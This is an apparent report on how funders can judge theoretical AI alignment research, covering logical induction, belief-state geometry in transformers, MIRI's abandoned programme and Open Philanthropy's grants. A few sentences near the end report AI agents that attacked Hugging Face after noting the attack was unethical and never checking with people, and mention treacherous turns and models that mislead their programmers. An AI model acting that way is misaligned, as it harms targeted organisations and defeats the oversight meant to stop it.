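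A sign of progress is informative if productive groups show it much more often than unproductive ones. Suppose a group has a 20% chance of being productive, or odds of 1 to 4. If 80% of productive groups and 40% of unproductive ones publish theorems, seeing theorems doubles the odds, which raises the chance to 33%. If 30% of productive groups but only 3% of unproductive ones make a striking, correct prediction, seeing one multiplies the original odds by ten, which raises the chance to 71%.

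### What the usual signs show

A theorem is only as useful as its definitions. The number of theorems a group publishes is also becoming a weaker sign of human insight, because AI can now prove hundreds of research-level results in one batch.

Resolving a confusion is closer to what MIRI wanted from deconfusion. But people can feel less confused without understanding more, for instance because they have replaced a hard question with an easier one. An outsider can ask for a specific case on which the theorists disagreed five years ago and now agree, and for the argument that settled it.

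Agreement is stronger evidence of progress when people reach it by different routes, as Church and Turing did in defining computation. In a field of perhaps 30 people who have read the same essays, agreement may only mean that they started from the same assumptions.

If outsiders take up a theory, that is some evidence of progress, because they have no stake in it and still found it worth their time. But they may like it for reasons unrelated to safety, and people sometimes ignore good theories for decades.

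A successful prediction about a real system is the hardest sign of progress to fake, because the system can behave differently from what the theory predicts. It still misleads if most people would have predicted the same thing, or if it concerns a part of the theory that has little to do with safety.

### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues at MIRI, addresses uncertainty about what follows from known facts, such as where a ball will leave a box whose blueprint is known. Philosophers and statisticians had recognised since at least 1950 that standard probability theory doesn't allow for this kind of uncertainty.

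The solution is an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and revises the probabilities each day, while a slower process produces proofs. Each probability acts as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. The algorithm counts as a logical inductor if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy and a limited amount to lose can make unlimited profits by trading at its prices.

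Suppose the reasoner kept pricing "this digit is a 7" at 50 cents for one distant digit of π after another. About one digit in ten is a 7, so a trader could sell these shares forever and gain an average of 40 cents on each. A logical inductor therefore has to learn to price them at about 10 cents, if there is no quick way to guess the digits.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved from this one condition that the reasoner's probabilities become logically consistent in the limit and that it often learns patterns long before it could prove them. The reasoner also comes to hold accurate beliefs about its own beliefs and to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones, without paradoxes of self-reference. This self-trust is relevant to how an AI could trust a successor, though trusting its own later beliefs is a much simpler case.

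"Logical Induction" acknowledges that nobody knew what would count as a satisfactory solution to the problem of logical uncertainty, so it lists properties that earlier writers had wanted a good reasoner to have. Many of these follow from the paper's single condition. This is better evidence of progress than meeting a standard set by the paper itself, because other people chose the properties, some of them decades earlier.

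"Logical Induction" calls its own algorithm "ultimately impractical". The algorithm uses computing power inefficiently and doesn't make decisions, and its guarantees hold only eventually, with poor limits on how long that takes. The paper also proves that changing a logical inductor's probabilities on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor. No record of a real system's behaviour, however long, could therefore show that the system isn't a logical inductor, so the condition for being one yields no testable predictions by itself.

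Later use of logical induction is easiest to trace among other theorists. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Demski named his essay "Radical Probabilism" as a highlight of his year. He accepted that it could be read as merely an explanation of logical induction, but thought it pointed to an important shift in perspective. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) uses the framework for bets on claims that nobody can settle, and calls it the "crown jewel" of research on logical uncertainty. There is no sign that an AI developer has used logical induction to train or test a model.

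Logical induction is a success at deconfusion, and it would be unfair to judge it as failed engineering. But a funder who expected the 2016 theorems to lead soon to safer AI designs would have been disappointed for ten years.

### Predicting the inside of a neural network

Physicists developed computational mechanics to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems, and it has since become a general theory of what an ideal predictor must keep track of. Adam Shai and his colleagues applied it to neural networks, with early support from PIBBSS, which runs a fellowship for interdisciplinary safety research.

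A machine prints a 0, then a 1, then a random binary digit, and repeats. An observer who starts watching at an unknown point gives each position in the cycle a probability of 1/3. If the machine prints a 1, it was either the fixed 1 or a random digit. The fixed 1 is twice as likely, so the observer now gives 2/3 to a random digit coming next and 1/3 to the fixed 0. If the machine then prints a 0, the fixed 0 and the fixed 1 are equally likely to come next.

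At this point the observer thinks 0 and 1 are equally likely, as at the start. But the observer's beliefs have changed, because one more digit will now reveal where the machine is in its cycle. An ideal predictor has to remember such differences even when they don't change the odds for the next digit.

The general rule for updating beliefs is

η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**).

Here η is a row of probabilities, one for each hidden state of the process. T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table that gives, for each state, the chance of producing x and moving to each next state. **1** is a column of ones, and dividing by the denominator makes the new probabilities add to 1. With three hidden states, each set of beliefs is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state. For some processes, the points an ideal observer can reach form an intricate fractal.

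Shai, Marzen and colleagues predicted in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024) that a network trained only to guess the next token would contain this shape. They trained a small transformer on a process with three hidden states and recorded its internal activations, 64 numbers at each position. Then they used linear regression to look for a flat, two-dimensional slice of those activations that matched the ideal beliefs. They found the fractal, and it became sharper during training.

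Regression can find patterns that aren't there, so the researchers repeated the analysis after shuffling which belief belonged to which input, and the fractal collapsed to a point. In a second process, many different beliefs imply the same next-token prediction. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between ideal beliefs with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions.

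Few people would have guessed the fractal without the theory, so the theory could easily have failed this test. But the theory implies only that an ideal predictor must keep the information about its beliefs somewhere, so the success of linear regression in finding it went beyond what the theory implies. Someone had already built a transformer by hand that solved the second task perfectly without keeping that information in a form linear regression could find.

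In February 2026 the group tested two rival predictions in *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026). They combined five independent processes, each with three dimensions of hidden state, into a single stream of tokens. A network would need 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions to track all the combinations together, but only 5 × 2 = 10 to track each process separately. Small transformers settled at about 10. When the processes weren't separable, the networks still treated them separately at first, even though this made them less accurate.

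This result doesn't fit the group's 2024 suggestion that the best possible predictor needs as many dimensions as the simplest model of the process has states. In this case, it would have needed 243 dimensions. Funders can judge a theory's progress far better if experiments can correct it in this way than if it is compatible with every result.

### Does it hold for real language models?

The evidence gets weaker as the setting becomes more natural. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six openly available language models long strings of the letters F, Q and V, generated by 40 hidden processes that the models had never trained on. Linear regression recovered the ideal beliefs from the models' activations, with the best R² ranging from 0.83 to 0.99. When Balcells and colleagues altered the part of the activations that represented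 beliefs, the models' predictions usually moved towards those implied by the new beliefs.

The researchers had selected processes that the models could predict well, and these produced strings of three letters, which are unlike ordinary writing. They also couldn't rule out that the models represent something else from which the beliefs happen to be recoverable.

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used something closer to ordinary language. One model wrote text while a hidden variable with eight states, arranged in a ring, influenced its choice of words. A small transformer trained on the text represented the ideal beliefs about that variable with an R² of 0.49. A control transformer, whose training text had the same eight states but no ring, scored 0.41 on the same documents, so most of the fit came from identifying the current state and little from learning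 how the states follow one another. In a separate, more favourable test, the true ring arrangement fitted the first transformer's representation of the states best out of 2,520 possible arrangements.

In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Google's Gemma-2-9B for promising shapes without a known answer to check them against, because nobody knows the true hidden states behind ordinary writing. Of 13 candidates, five passed a test of whether the whole shape predicted the next token better than any single feature in it. Experiments that altered the model supported only one of these five, which seems to track whether a text is in the first, second or third person. Levinson calls the findings preliminary. According to the paper's text, none of three random comparison groups passed the predictive test, but according to a caption, one did.

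The newest extension deals with interacting agents, which brings it closest to agent foundations. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on the joint behaviour of two simulated agents that respond to each other. The networks kept separate beliefs about each agent. When the researchers replaced the belief about one agent, the predictions moved about 98% of the way to those of an ideal observer with the new belief, although this didn't work well for every process they tried.

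An "agent" here, however, is just anything that uses a memory to turn inputs into outputs, and it needn't have goals. Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that any joint process can be described as agents in feedback. This makes their framework general, but it also means that successfully describing a system this way isn't evidence that it contains real agents. It would be more informative to find that describing a particular system as several agents takes far fewer dimensions than describing it as a whole.

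Few of these papers provide independent confirmation of the theory. The study of six language models has three authors who work at Simplex, Shai's research organisation, which also supported Levinson. Two of Ehrlich's co-authors helped write the February study. Jerpelea's study, from Columbia University, appears to be the exception, but its main measure gave the theory only modest support.

Computational mechanics has passed tests of a kind that agent foundations researchers have rarely attempted, but those tests concern what a model believes, and safety researchers also need to know what it is trying to do. Reading a model's beliefs could still be useful, for example to find out whether it thinks it is being tested, but nobody has yet shown that the method works for anything so complicated. Shai's group also started with mature mathematics from physics, while theorists of goals and corrigibility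 are still looking for basic definitions.

### What MIRI concluded about its own research

MIRI's leaders gave up on their favourite programme before most outsiders could have assessed it. The programme began in 2017 as a search for new foundations for AI that would be easier to align and wouldn't depend on standard machine learning. Most of the work was secret. In December 2019 MIRI thought it was making "steady progress", though it was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, Soares wrote in MIRI's 2020 statement that the project had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus.

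MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) reported to donors that the research had produced less concrete progress than expected, so MIRI was scaling it back. MIRI expected to spend slightly over $7.4 million that year on all its work.

Within twelve months, the people best placed to judge the programme went from seeing steady progress to seeing failure. They may have been right about the progress, since research can advance steadily and still be too slow. Soares said this was part of the reason, given how soon he thought general AI might arrive. But the researchers' sense of progress would have been very weak evidence for a funder deciding whether to renew support. Because the work was secret, outsiders also had no results to check.

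Soares also didn't know why the project had failed. The possible causes he listed were mistakes in carrying it out, the difficulty of the subject and flaws in the underlying theory. If the team made mistakes, funding another team to pursue the same idea might work, but if the theory was flawed, more money would be wasted. Some MIRI staff, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory, and a few tried to rescue it.

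The verdict did not cover everything this report calls agent foundations. MIRI described Garrabrant's Cartesian frames and Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism as its most interesting public work that year. Cartesian frames are a way of modelling agents without assuming a fixed boundary between agent and environment. Infra-Bayesianism deals with reasoners whose hypotheses may all be false. MIRI continued to host several research projects afterwards, which its leaders thought were all worth funding, though none seemed promising enough to concentrate on.

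MIRI (2024) announced that its Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of June 2024 and continue as independent researchers. According to *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024), senior leaders had also considered giving the team a new focus, or making it an independent group with its own funding under MIRI's sponsorship.

By then they were pessimistic about much more than one team's work. MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reported that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected and made them more pessimistic. A reader's comment on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) quotes a footnote that attributes to Soares and Yudkowsky the stronger view that humanity shouldn't attempt technical alignment at its present level of ability, and should first find ways to make people smarter. Anyone who holds that view has reason to stop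 funding experiments too. The team's departure is therefore weaker evidence against agent foundations in particular than the failure that Soares admitted in 2020.

### Does good theory need quick feedback?

Kidd's post explaining his grants also started an argument about how theorists should work. He had funded PIBBSS and worried that it was moving from unusual theoretical ideas towards mainstream interpretability.

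Nora Ammann, who co-founded PIBBSS and led it until June 2024, replied that she hadn't been entirely happy with its research output after two years. She had seen many theories that felt compelling but led to nothing useful, because nothing forced the researchers to turn abstract notions into something they could test. She still wanted projects to start from theory, but she thought researchers can't tell from theory alone where to go next, or even whether they are making progress. She thought a good theory eventually lets people intervene in the world or design things that reliably do what they intended. Her example of success was Shai's work, though she noted that his ideas were already fairly mature when PIBBSS began supporting them.

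Lucas Teixeira, who helped run PIBBSS after her and co-authored the 2024 fractal study, preferred immediate feedback from today's neural networks to the older sequence of philosophy, then mathematics, then engineering. But he regarded current models only as stand-ins for the systems that worry people, and thought researchers who forgot this would make mistakes.

Adam Scholl objected that most work that founded a new field used evidence, but often in ways that looked nothing like the normal science of its day. He found it hard to imagine Darwin, Carnot or Shannon saying their work depended on immediate feedback from existing systems.

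He is right that the feedback was slow. Darwin thought of natural selection in 1838 and published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859, and he never watched one species turn into another. Sadi Carnot's 1824 book showed, by reasoning about an ideal engine that nobody could build, that the temperatures a heat engine works between limit its efficiency. In 1948 Shannon proved that codes exist that allow almost error-free communication up to a definite rate, but engineers didn't get close to that rate until the 1990s.

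But Darwin, Carnot and Shannon all worked close to evidence. Darwin spent eight years dissecting barnacles, bred pigeons, and soaked seeds in salt water to see whether they could survive an ocean crossing. Steam engines had been pumping water out of mines for a century when Carnot wrote, and he discussed how well real ones performed. Shannon worked for a telephone company and had spent part of the war on secure communications. Teixeira similarly replied that he would be surprised if Carnot and Shannon had not benefited from the industry of their time. He accepted slow or unusual feedback but objected to the idea that theorists must do years of philosophy before they look at real systems.

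Turing would have been a better example for Scholl, since he described a universal computer before anyone had built one, though even he started from something familiar, a person calculating with pencil and paper. All four, like Newton, are famous because they succeeded.

The history therefore supports contact with evidence more strongly than it supports speed. Teixeira and Altair still disagree about whether today's language models can inform a theory of agency as steam engines informed the theory of heat. Teixeira thinks the models are close enough to agents to learn from, while Altair thinks they don't display the phenomenon he wants to explain. If Altair is right, his theory still needs other cases to explain, and he could test a definition of agency on animals, companies or chess programs.

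Carnot's case also shows why funders may need patience. Hardly anyone used his book for ten years, and it became central to physics only around 1850. A funder who required uptake by outsiders within five years would have stopped paying him, even though no real engine had beaten his limit, which was a reason to continue.

### Milestones to set in advance

A funder can avoid relying on a group's own sense of progress by agreeing on milestones before the grant starts. A three-year grant for work on corrigibility, for example, could use these:

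| By the end of | Milestone | What a miss would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | The group publishes the tests that a good definition must pass, and an informed sceptic accepts them as fair | The group doesn't yet know what it is looking for |
| Year 2 | Outsiders who apply the definition to new cases agree on the answers, and a month of searching by people and AI finds no simple loophole | The definition is vague or wrong |
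| Year 3 | The theory makes a prediction about a real system that a rival view contradicts, and an unconnected team tests it | The theory is too far from real AI to guide anyone yet |

The first milestone is based on what went well with logical induction, where other people had set the standard. The last is based on the choice between 10 and 242 dimensions. It should include a control like Jerpelea's, because an R² of 0.49 means little until someone has measured the score for a network without the relevant structure.

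Theorists might choose milestones that they would reach even if their theory were useless. To guard against this, the funder can ask a supporter how likely the group is to reach each milestone if its approach is sound, and a sceptic how likely it is if the approach is mistaken. If both answers are around 70%, the milestone is useless as a test. If they are 70% and 20%, a funder who began 20% confident that the approach is sound should move to 47% after a success and to 9% after a failure. Two successes in a row would justify 75%, and two failures 3%, if the milestones test different things.

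The funder should also decide beforehand what to do at each level of confidence, such as doubling the group above 60% and closing it below 5%. Outside reviewers can help, as Open Philanthropy found when it commissioned reviews of MIRI's papers, but they need to know what to look for.

A group that a funder keeps mainly as an option needs a different test, because its value lies in how much faster the field could expand with its help. The funder could give two capable mathematicians from outside the field three months to start work on one of the group's open problems, one with the group's help and one with only its published papers. If both get equally far, the papers may be enough, and the funder has less reason to keep the group together. With only two people, differences in talent could easily decide the result, so the funder should repeat the trial with each new intake. The trials cost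 little, since the newcomers would need training anyway.

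## What funders have decided

Open Philanthropy faced most of these difficulties in 2016, when it tried to evaluate MIRI's research for a possible grant. Few funders have explained a decision about funding theoretical research in as much detail, and even fewer have included numbers.

MIRI sent Open Philanthropy five results it considered particularly noteworthy. Four dealt with logical uncertainty and one with how a system can reason about systems like itself. Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff to learn what an extra researcher would add. It commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student, and consulted four technical advisers: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand why the research might make AI safer.

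Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress and, more tentatively, that its research had little potential to reduce risk compared with other work Open Philanthropy could support. It likened MIRI's total output to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. Open Philanthropy's advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

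### What the reviewers objected to

The individual reviews were more varied. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) includes high praise for a paper on software that checks proofs about its own future versions. Such a program might install an update only after proving that the update will never overwrite a certain file. The paper's method lets the program trust an update that will check the next update, and so on, for as many levels as the user assumes at the start. The outside reviewer thought only about 20 people had the background to begin such a project immediately. But nobody had yet tried the method on a program that updates itself, and both internal reviewers doubted that practical AI systems would run into the problem it solves.

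"Inductive Coherence", a forerunner of logical induction, impressed them less. It gives an algorithm for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, and one reviewer pointed out that its running time grows doubly exponentially. If a problem of size n takes 2^(2^n) steps, a problem of size 5 takes about four billion steps and one of size 10 takes more than 10^308. An internal reviewer objected that a guarantee of eventually detecting patterns makes a reasoner stronger without making it safer. A system that meets the guarantee could still be overconfident when it has to act, and a system that misses patterns can be safe if it estimates its own uncertainty accurately.

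Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, agreed with much of the criticism, but he counted a doubly exponential algorithm as progress because earlier ideals of reasoning could not run on any computer at all. He thought the real disagreement was about how hard it is to align a smarter-than-human AI without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and about how far basic research can change the kind of AI that people build first. The last ten years are evidence against his view on the second point, since companies continued with deep learning and theory had little visible influence on that choice.

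The internal reviewer also listed situations in which "Inductive Coherence" could matter, including one where future AI is radically different from the systems of 2016 and one where takeoff is so fast that any forethought would be valuable. This is the hedge argument, and it implies that a funder who expects gradual progress should value the research less. Another reviewer added that very different AI would probably also take longer to arrive, which would make the work less urgent.

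Before the reviews, MIRI had predicted that people would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. If so, a poor review is weak evidence against the research, because good research would get one too. MIRI staff also complained that Open Philanthropy had left out the only paper they sent that was written for an academic audience. These are fair points, but supporters of worthless research could also correctly predict bad reviews, so a funder who accepts MIRI's explanation still needs other evidence that the research is good.

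Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000. It decided against giving about $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers, though it thought it could have defended any annual amount from zero to $1.5 million. It gave something because it distrusted its own assessment, expected traditional funders to neglect such work, and saw value in having some people study how standard approaches could go wrong. It also wanted to recognise MIRI's early role in describing the alignment problem and to compensate its staff for time spent on the review, so the $500,000 overstates what Open Philanthropy thought the theory alone was worth.

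### Dewey's 20% and 10%

In 2017 Dewey, who by then led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, published his own assessment of HRAD. He agreed with MIRI that existing theories of reasoning were unsatisfying and that people might be unable to correct some advanced systems once they were running, but he doubted that HRAD would solve the problem.

He first estimated that if HRAD reached a high level of maturity and people had done relatively little other alignment research, it would have about a 20% chance of significantly helping researchers build aligned AI. The figure was low partly because he could find no case in which a complete, axiomatic description of an AI system had helped anyone predict or fix its problems. HRAD also had few strong advocates among AI researchers, even those who took the risks seriously.

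Dewey knew that experts can overlook good work. He thought MIRI's research on decision theory was a very significant step forward for philosophy, though few professional philosophers had taken it up. But he had spoken to a handful of philosophers who had seriously evaluated that research and thought well of it, and HRAD had no similar group of admirers.

He then dropped the assumption that little other research would take place. He was about 75% confident that other research looked more promising, especially training AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. If that succeeded, HRAD would add little, so he lowered his 20% estimate to around 10%.

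The lower figure is the relevant one for a grant, because other research would continue even if funders paid MIRI. Suppose mature HRAD would help in 20 of 100 possible futures if it were nearly the only research available. In ten of those 20, other methods would work anyway, so HRAD would make a difference, and be worth funding as a hedge, only in the other ten.

Even 10% is fairly generous. To reach it, a funder who gives other research an 80% chance of being enough would have to expect mature HRAD to help in half of the remaining cases. Dewey's figure is also conditional on HRAD maturing. If HRAD had a one in five chance of maturing in time, its chance of helping would be 2%, and lower if developers might not use it.

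His confidence in other research depended partly on gradual progress. If a lack of basic understanding exposed AI to many unforeseen problems, he expected some to appear as failures in earlier systems, where safety researchers would notice them and could then turn to HRAD. He was fairly sure that some failures would not appear early, such as a treacherous turn, in which a system misbehaves only once it is very capable. But he thought it more likely that some informative failures would come early than that all would come too late.

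### From 10% to a recommendation

Three other considerations determined how much support Dewey recommended. He expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants to come from getting more people to understand both machine learning and its risks, which counted against HRAD because it attracted few machine learning researchers. The other two considerations counted in HRAD's favour. Other researchers and funders were much more likely to neglect it than other alignment work, and MIRI could expand if it had more money, whereas other technical safety work generally took a lot of staff time as well.

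Dewey concluded that funders should support enough HRAD to keep building evidence about whether it would apply to advanced AI. He wanted other AI researchers to have chances to come across it, and funders to be reasonably likely to find out if it was more important than it looked. MIRI's existing size seemed about right to him for this, and he was ambivalent about paying for MIRI to grow.

This is an option-value argument, though Dewey didn't use the term. He was willing to fund a group large enough to produce evidence, and to wait for that evidence before deciding whether to fund a larger programme.

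He had no clear rule for when to exercise the option. He said attempts to apply axiomatic descriptions to real AI systems would be very informative and were the most likely thing to raise his confidence. More advocates among AI researchers would also have changed his mind, but he wasn't sure how many it would take. He named no result that would have made him recommend stopping. Open Philanthropy had been slightly stricter in 2016, when it wrote that it was unlikely to keep renewing its support after two or three years without a stronger case for the research.

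### Soares's reply

Soares called Dewey's account of MIRI's reasoning decent but wanted to change one step. Dewey had written that even minor mistakes in an advanced AI's design would probably cause catastrophic misalignment. Soares preferred to say that many seemingly small mistakes early in the design process could make the system extremely difficult to align.

He compared them to the decision by the designers of the C programming language, in the early 1970s, to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. A program that misses the marker can read or write past the end of the text, and attackers have exploited this ever since.

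Soares thought a safety-conscious team was more likely to fail to build general AI at all, or to build a misaligned system and easily see the problem but be unable to work out how to fix it, than to be surprised by a disaster. Wentworth, by contrast, grants that people can probably fix the problems they can see.

The C example only partly supports Soares. Programmers discovered the flaw through trial and error, and many later languages avoid it, but they couldn't easily replace the enormous amount of code that people had already written. AI companies could face the same difficulty if something were wrong with the way they train every model. Theory can prevent this kind of mistake only if researchers develop it before companies commit to an approach, and companies have already committed to deep learning. Unless a new architecture replaces it, much of the benefit Soares described is no longer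 available.

He also played down the "unknown unknowns" that Dewey had put at the centre of MIRI's case. He wrote that MIRI often worked with failures it thought were easy to foresee, but chose basic problems because solving them should help with many failures at once. Dewey found this confusing, because Soares had explained the research on logical uncertainty without naming any failure it would prevent. MIRI's side gave examples, including a system that has an incentive to mislead its programmers and one whose goals match the intended goals only while it is weak, and argued that a better basic understanding of agents would make all of these easier to address.

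That position is coherent, and basic science often works this way. But it no longer connects a theorem to any particular danger, so it is very hard for a funder to check whether a year of research has reduced any risk.

### The grants grew faster than the confidence

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy renewed its support for MIRI sooner than planned and raised it to $3.75 million over three years. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017), the main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by an outstanding machine learning researcher with an interest in safety. Its advisers' opinions, on balance, still left it sceptical, but it now saw a much more robust case that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable. It had also made several other AI grants by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would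 look like a strong endorsement.

How much one enthusiastic review should count depends on how many people the funder asked. Suppose a qualified reviewer has a 20% chance of being enthusiastic about valuable research and a 5% chance of being enthusiastic about research that isn't valuable. If a funder starts at Dewey's 10%, asks one person and gets an enthusiastic answer, it should raise its estimate to about 31%. If it asks ten people and exactly one is enthusiastic, it should lower its estimate slightly, to just under 9%. Open Philanthropy didn't say how many people it had asked about logical induction, though it said it had previously found nobody as well qualified who was comparably excited.

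A committee of staff and trusted outsiders set the size of the next two grants. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* explains that each member proposed how to divide a fixed budget among several organisations, and Open Philanthropy averaged the proposals. Averaging favours research that divides opinion. If three of five members would give nothing and two would give $5 million each, the average is $2 million, while a majority vote would give nothing. Open Philanthropy adopted the method because it struggled to decide grant sizes and hadn't understood these organisations well enough to hold them properly to account. It warned that donors sometimes overestimated the depth of its investigations.

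| Grant to MIRI | Amount | Period | How Open Philanthropy chose the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | One year | A compromise between nothing and $1.5 million |
| October 2017 | $3.75 million | Three years | About half of MIRI's annual budget |
| February 2019 | $2.65 million, including a later addition | Two years | Average of committee members' votes |
| 2020 | $7.70 million | Two years | Average of committee members' votes |

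The four grants come to about $14.6 million. MIRI (2020) calculated that the last one, together with money still due from 2019, would provide $4.38 million a year, or roughly 60% of its predicted budget for 2020 and 2021. This annual amount is nearly nine times the 2016 figure. About $1.46 million of the 2020 grant came from Ben Delo, co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, who had begun giving in partnership with Open Philanthropy.

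Open Philanthropy's stated reasons hardly changed over the same period. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) and its page on the 2020 grant both refer to the earlier pros and cons, and neither offers a new assessment of the research. Dewey's reasoning gave no grounds to expect such growth, since he thought MIRI was already about the right size.

Open Philanthropy's support for agent foundations was also smaller than these sums suggest. It gave the money for MIRI's work in general, and from 2017 to 2020 MIRI concentrated on the engineering-heavy programme that it later judged to have largely failed. The biggest grant came about eight months before MIRI announced that judgement. The grants are better evidence that Open Philanthropy trusted MIRI than that it had come to believe in HRAD.

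MIRI's Agent Foundations team left in June 2024, after a shift towards raising awareness and researching governance that MIRI (2024) says began the year before. Demski, in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), wrote that MIRI had eliminated the team, and that more than a month later he had neither a job nor a grant. He had spent much of his research time in the first half of the year on the decision about the team's future, and later on applications. This was the time for any funder who saw the team as an option worth preserving to pay for it.

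### Which of Dewey's premises have held up?

Dewey and the 2016 advisers expected HRAD to be least useful if advanced AI came soon and resembled existing machine learning. Halfway through the 20-year period the advisers considered, deep learning has produced agents that can prove new theorems and break into companies. Both conditions seem to hold, however one defines transformative AI, and they are a stronger argument against HRAD now than they were in 2017.

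Dewey was half right in his hopes for learning from people, since language models do learn from human writing and developers then refine them with human feedback. He also thought that this could make AI safe, because a system whose reasoning people endorsed could reach a very harmful decision only through steps that people would approve of. He hoped such systems would check in with people when a situation was unfamiliar or the stakes were high.

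But developers now also train models heavily on whether they get results, regardless of the reasoning behind them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face often wrote that the attack was unethical, then continued without checking with anyone. Dewey had quoted Christiano's argument that an AI needs only a vague understanding of people to know that they would not approve of being killed. Models have that kind of understanding, but it didn't stop the agents in July.

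Schmidt Sciences, a major funder, now shares the worry about current methods. *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), which sets out the philanthropy's priorities for technical research, calls existing alignment techniques insufficient because they often shape surface behaviour in ways that fail in new or adversarial situations. A funder who repeated Dewey's calculation should therefore assign a lower probability to other research making HRAD redundant. However, the weakness of current training methods also makes every other alternative more valuable, including interpretability and monitoring.

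These changes could roughly cancel out. Suppose the success of deep learning lowers Dewey's 20% to 12%, and other research now makes HRAD redundant in a third of those cases instead of half. The figure that matters for a grant would then be 8%, close to his original 10%.

Dewey's prediction that some informative failures would come early has also held up. He expected such failures to show researchers whether they needed something like HRAD. So far the leading companies have responded with better monitoring and security, which may mean HRAD isn't needed. But Dewey also allowed that early failures might not show clearly enough whether it is, and the events of 2026 don't rule that out.

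Dewey doubted that a theory of ideal prediction would usefully describe a neural network, because the two might work with very different concepts. Shai's group partly answered this objection when it predicted and found the fractal, which strengthens the case for theory. Dewey had said that an attempt of this kind would be informative.

Dewey also raised his estimate because he respected MIRI. He saw its researchers as thoughtful people with a good record, and they were far more optimistic about HRAD than he was, so he thought it would be wrong to give their view a probability as low as 1%. MIRI's leaders have since become pessimistic about all technical alignment work. Some of the researchers who left still believe in agent foundations, but a funder who defers to the institute's judgement no longer has this reason to support the research.

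### Kidd's $25,000 for PIBBSS

By 2024, agent foundations research depended more on individual donors. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, gave PIBBSS $25,000, enough to pay a theorist for about two months. He gave it through Manifund, a website where people with grant budgets choose projects to support.

His main reason was to hedge. He described much of what PIBBSS supports as basic research, some of it unlikely to succeed, that might be critical if things go worse than he expects. He was thinking of futures where early AI systems fail to help with alignment, or where a sharp left turn or an intelligence explosion is more likely than he thinks. He also mentioned the possibility that general AI arrives later than expected. James challenged him on the fast-takeoff cases.

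Kidd also used a portfolio argument, treating the whole field as the portfolio. He thought MATS, with about half its technical research basic and half applied, had the better strategy when judged alone. But he argued that AI companies and MATS already supported a wide range of work, so PIBBSS could add more by backing unusual ideas that existing institutions neglect. He thought it could also develop connectors, who may need 12 to 24 months of training, while MATS offers ten weeks. He cited several people PIBBSS had supported, only some of whom work on agent foundations. They include Shai, the decision theorist Martín Soto, and Gabriel Weil, who works on making AI companies legally liable for harm.

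Besides his worry that PIBBSS was drifting towards mainstream interpretability, he wasn't confident in how it selected applicants. He admitted that he didn't really know how to evaluate speculative basic research and preferred to defer to experts, whom he expected PIBBSS to provide. That is a reasonable way to choose projects, but it means the donor relies on the grantee to judge its own research.

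Kidd also acknowledged that PIBBSS already had a large budget, so his money would make less difference there than at a smaller project. For example, if other donors would have covered 80% of the gap anyway, $25,000 would add only $5,000 of new research. He gave the minimum the project needed to go ahead, partly to leave others time to consider it. But a well-funded organisation can still do neglected research, and Kidd thought the grant meaningful because the large AI safety funders had been moving away from agent foundations and interpretability.

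### Funding programmes in 2025 and 2026

Theoretical research broader than agent foundations has since gained a large public funder. The UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropies. According to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the total has reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. More than 800 applicants from 42 countries applied in the first round. The institute shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60, or about 7.5% of applications.

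The projects come from fields such as mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science, and the three the institute describes are all partly theoretical. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building an AI in which one component proposes hypotheses and another, trained to be as little like an agent as possible, checks them. Economists led by Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of incentives and information to AI, including to what a system should remember or forget. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are developing a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution.

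None of these is clearly agent foundations. The Stanford researchers will test their method on transformers at a meaningful scale, and LawZero plans to build a system. The institute judged applications partly on feasibility and on whether anyone could act on the results, which probably makes it harder for a theorist to get funded if they expect their work to have no practical use for ten years.

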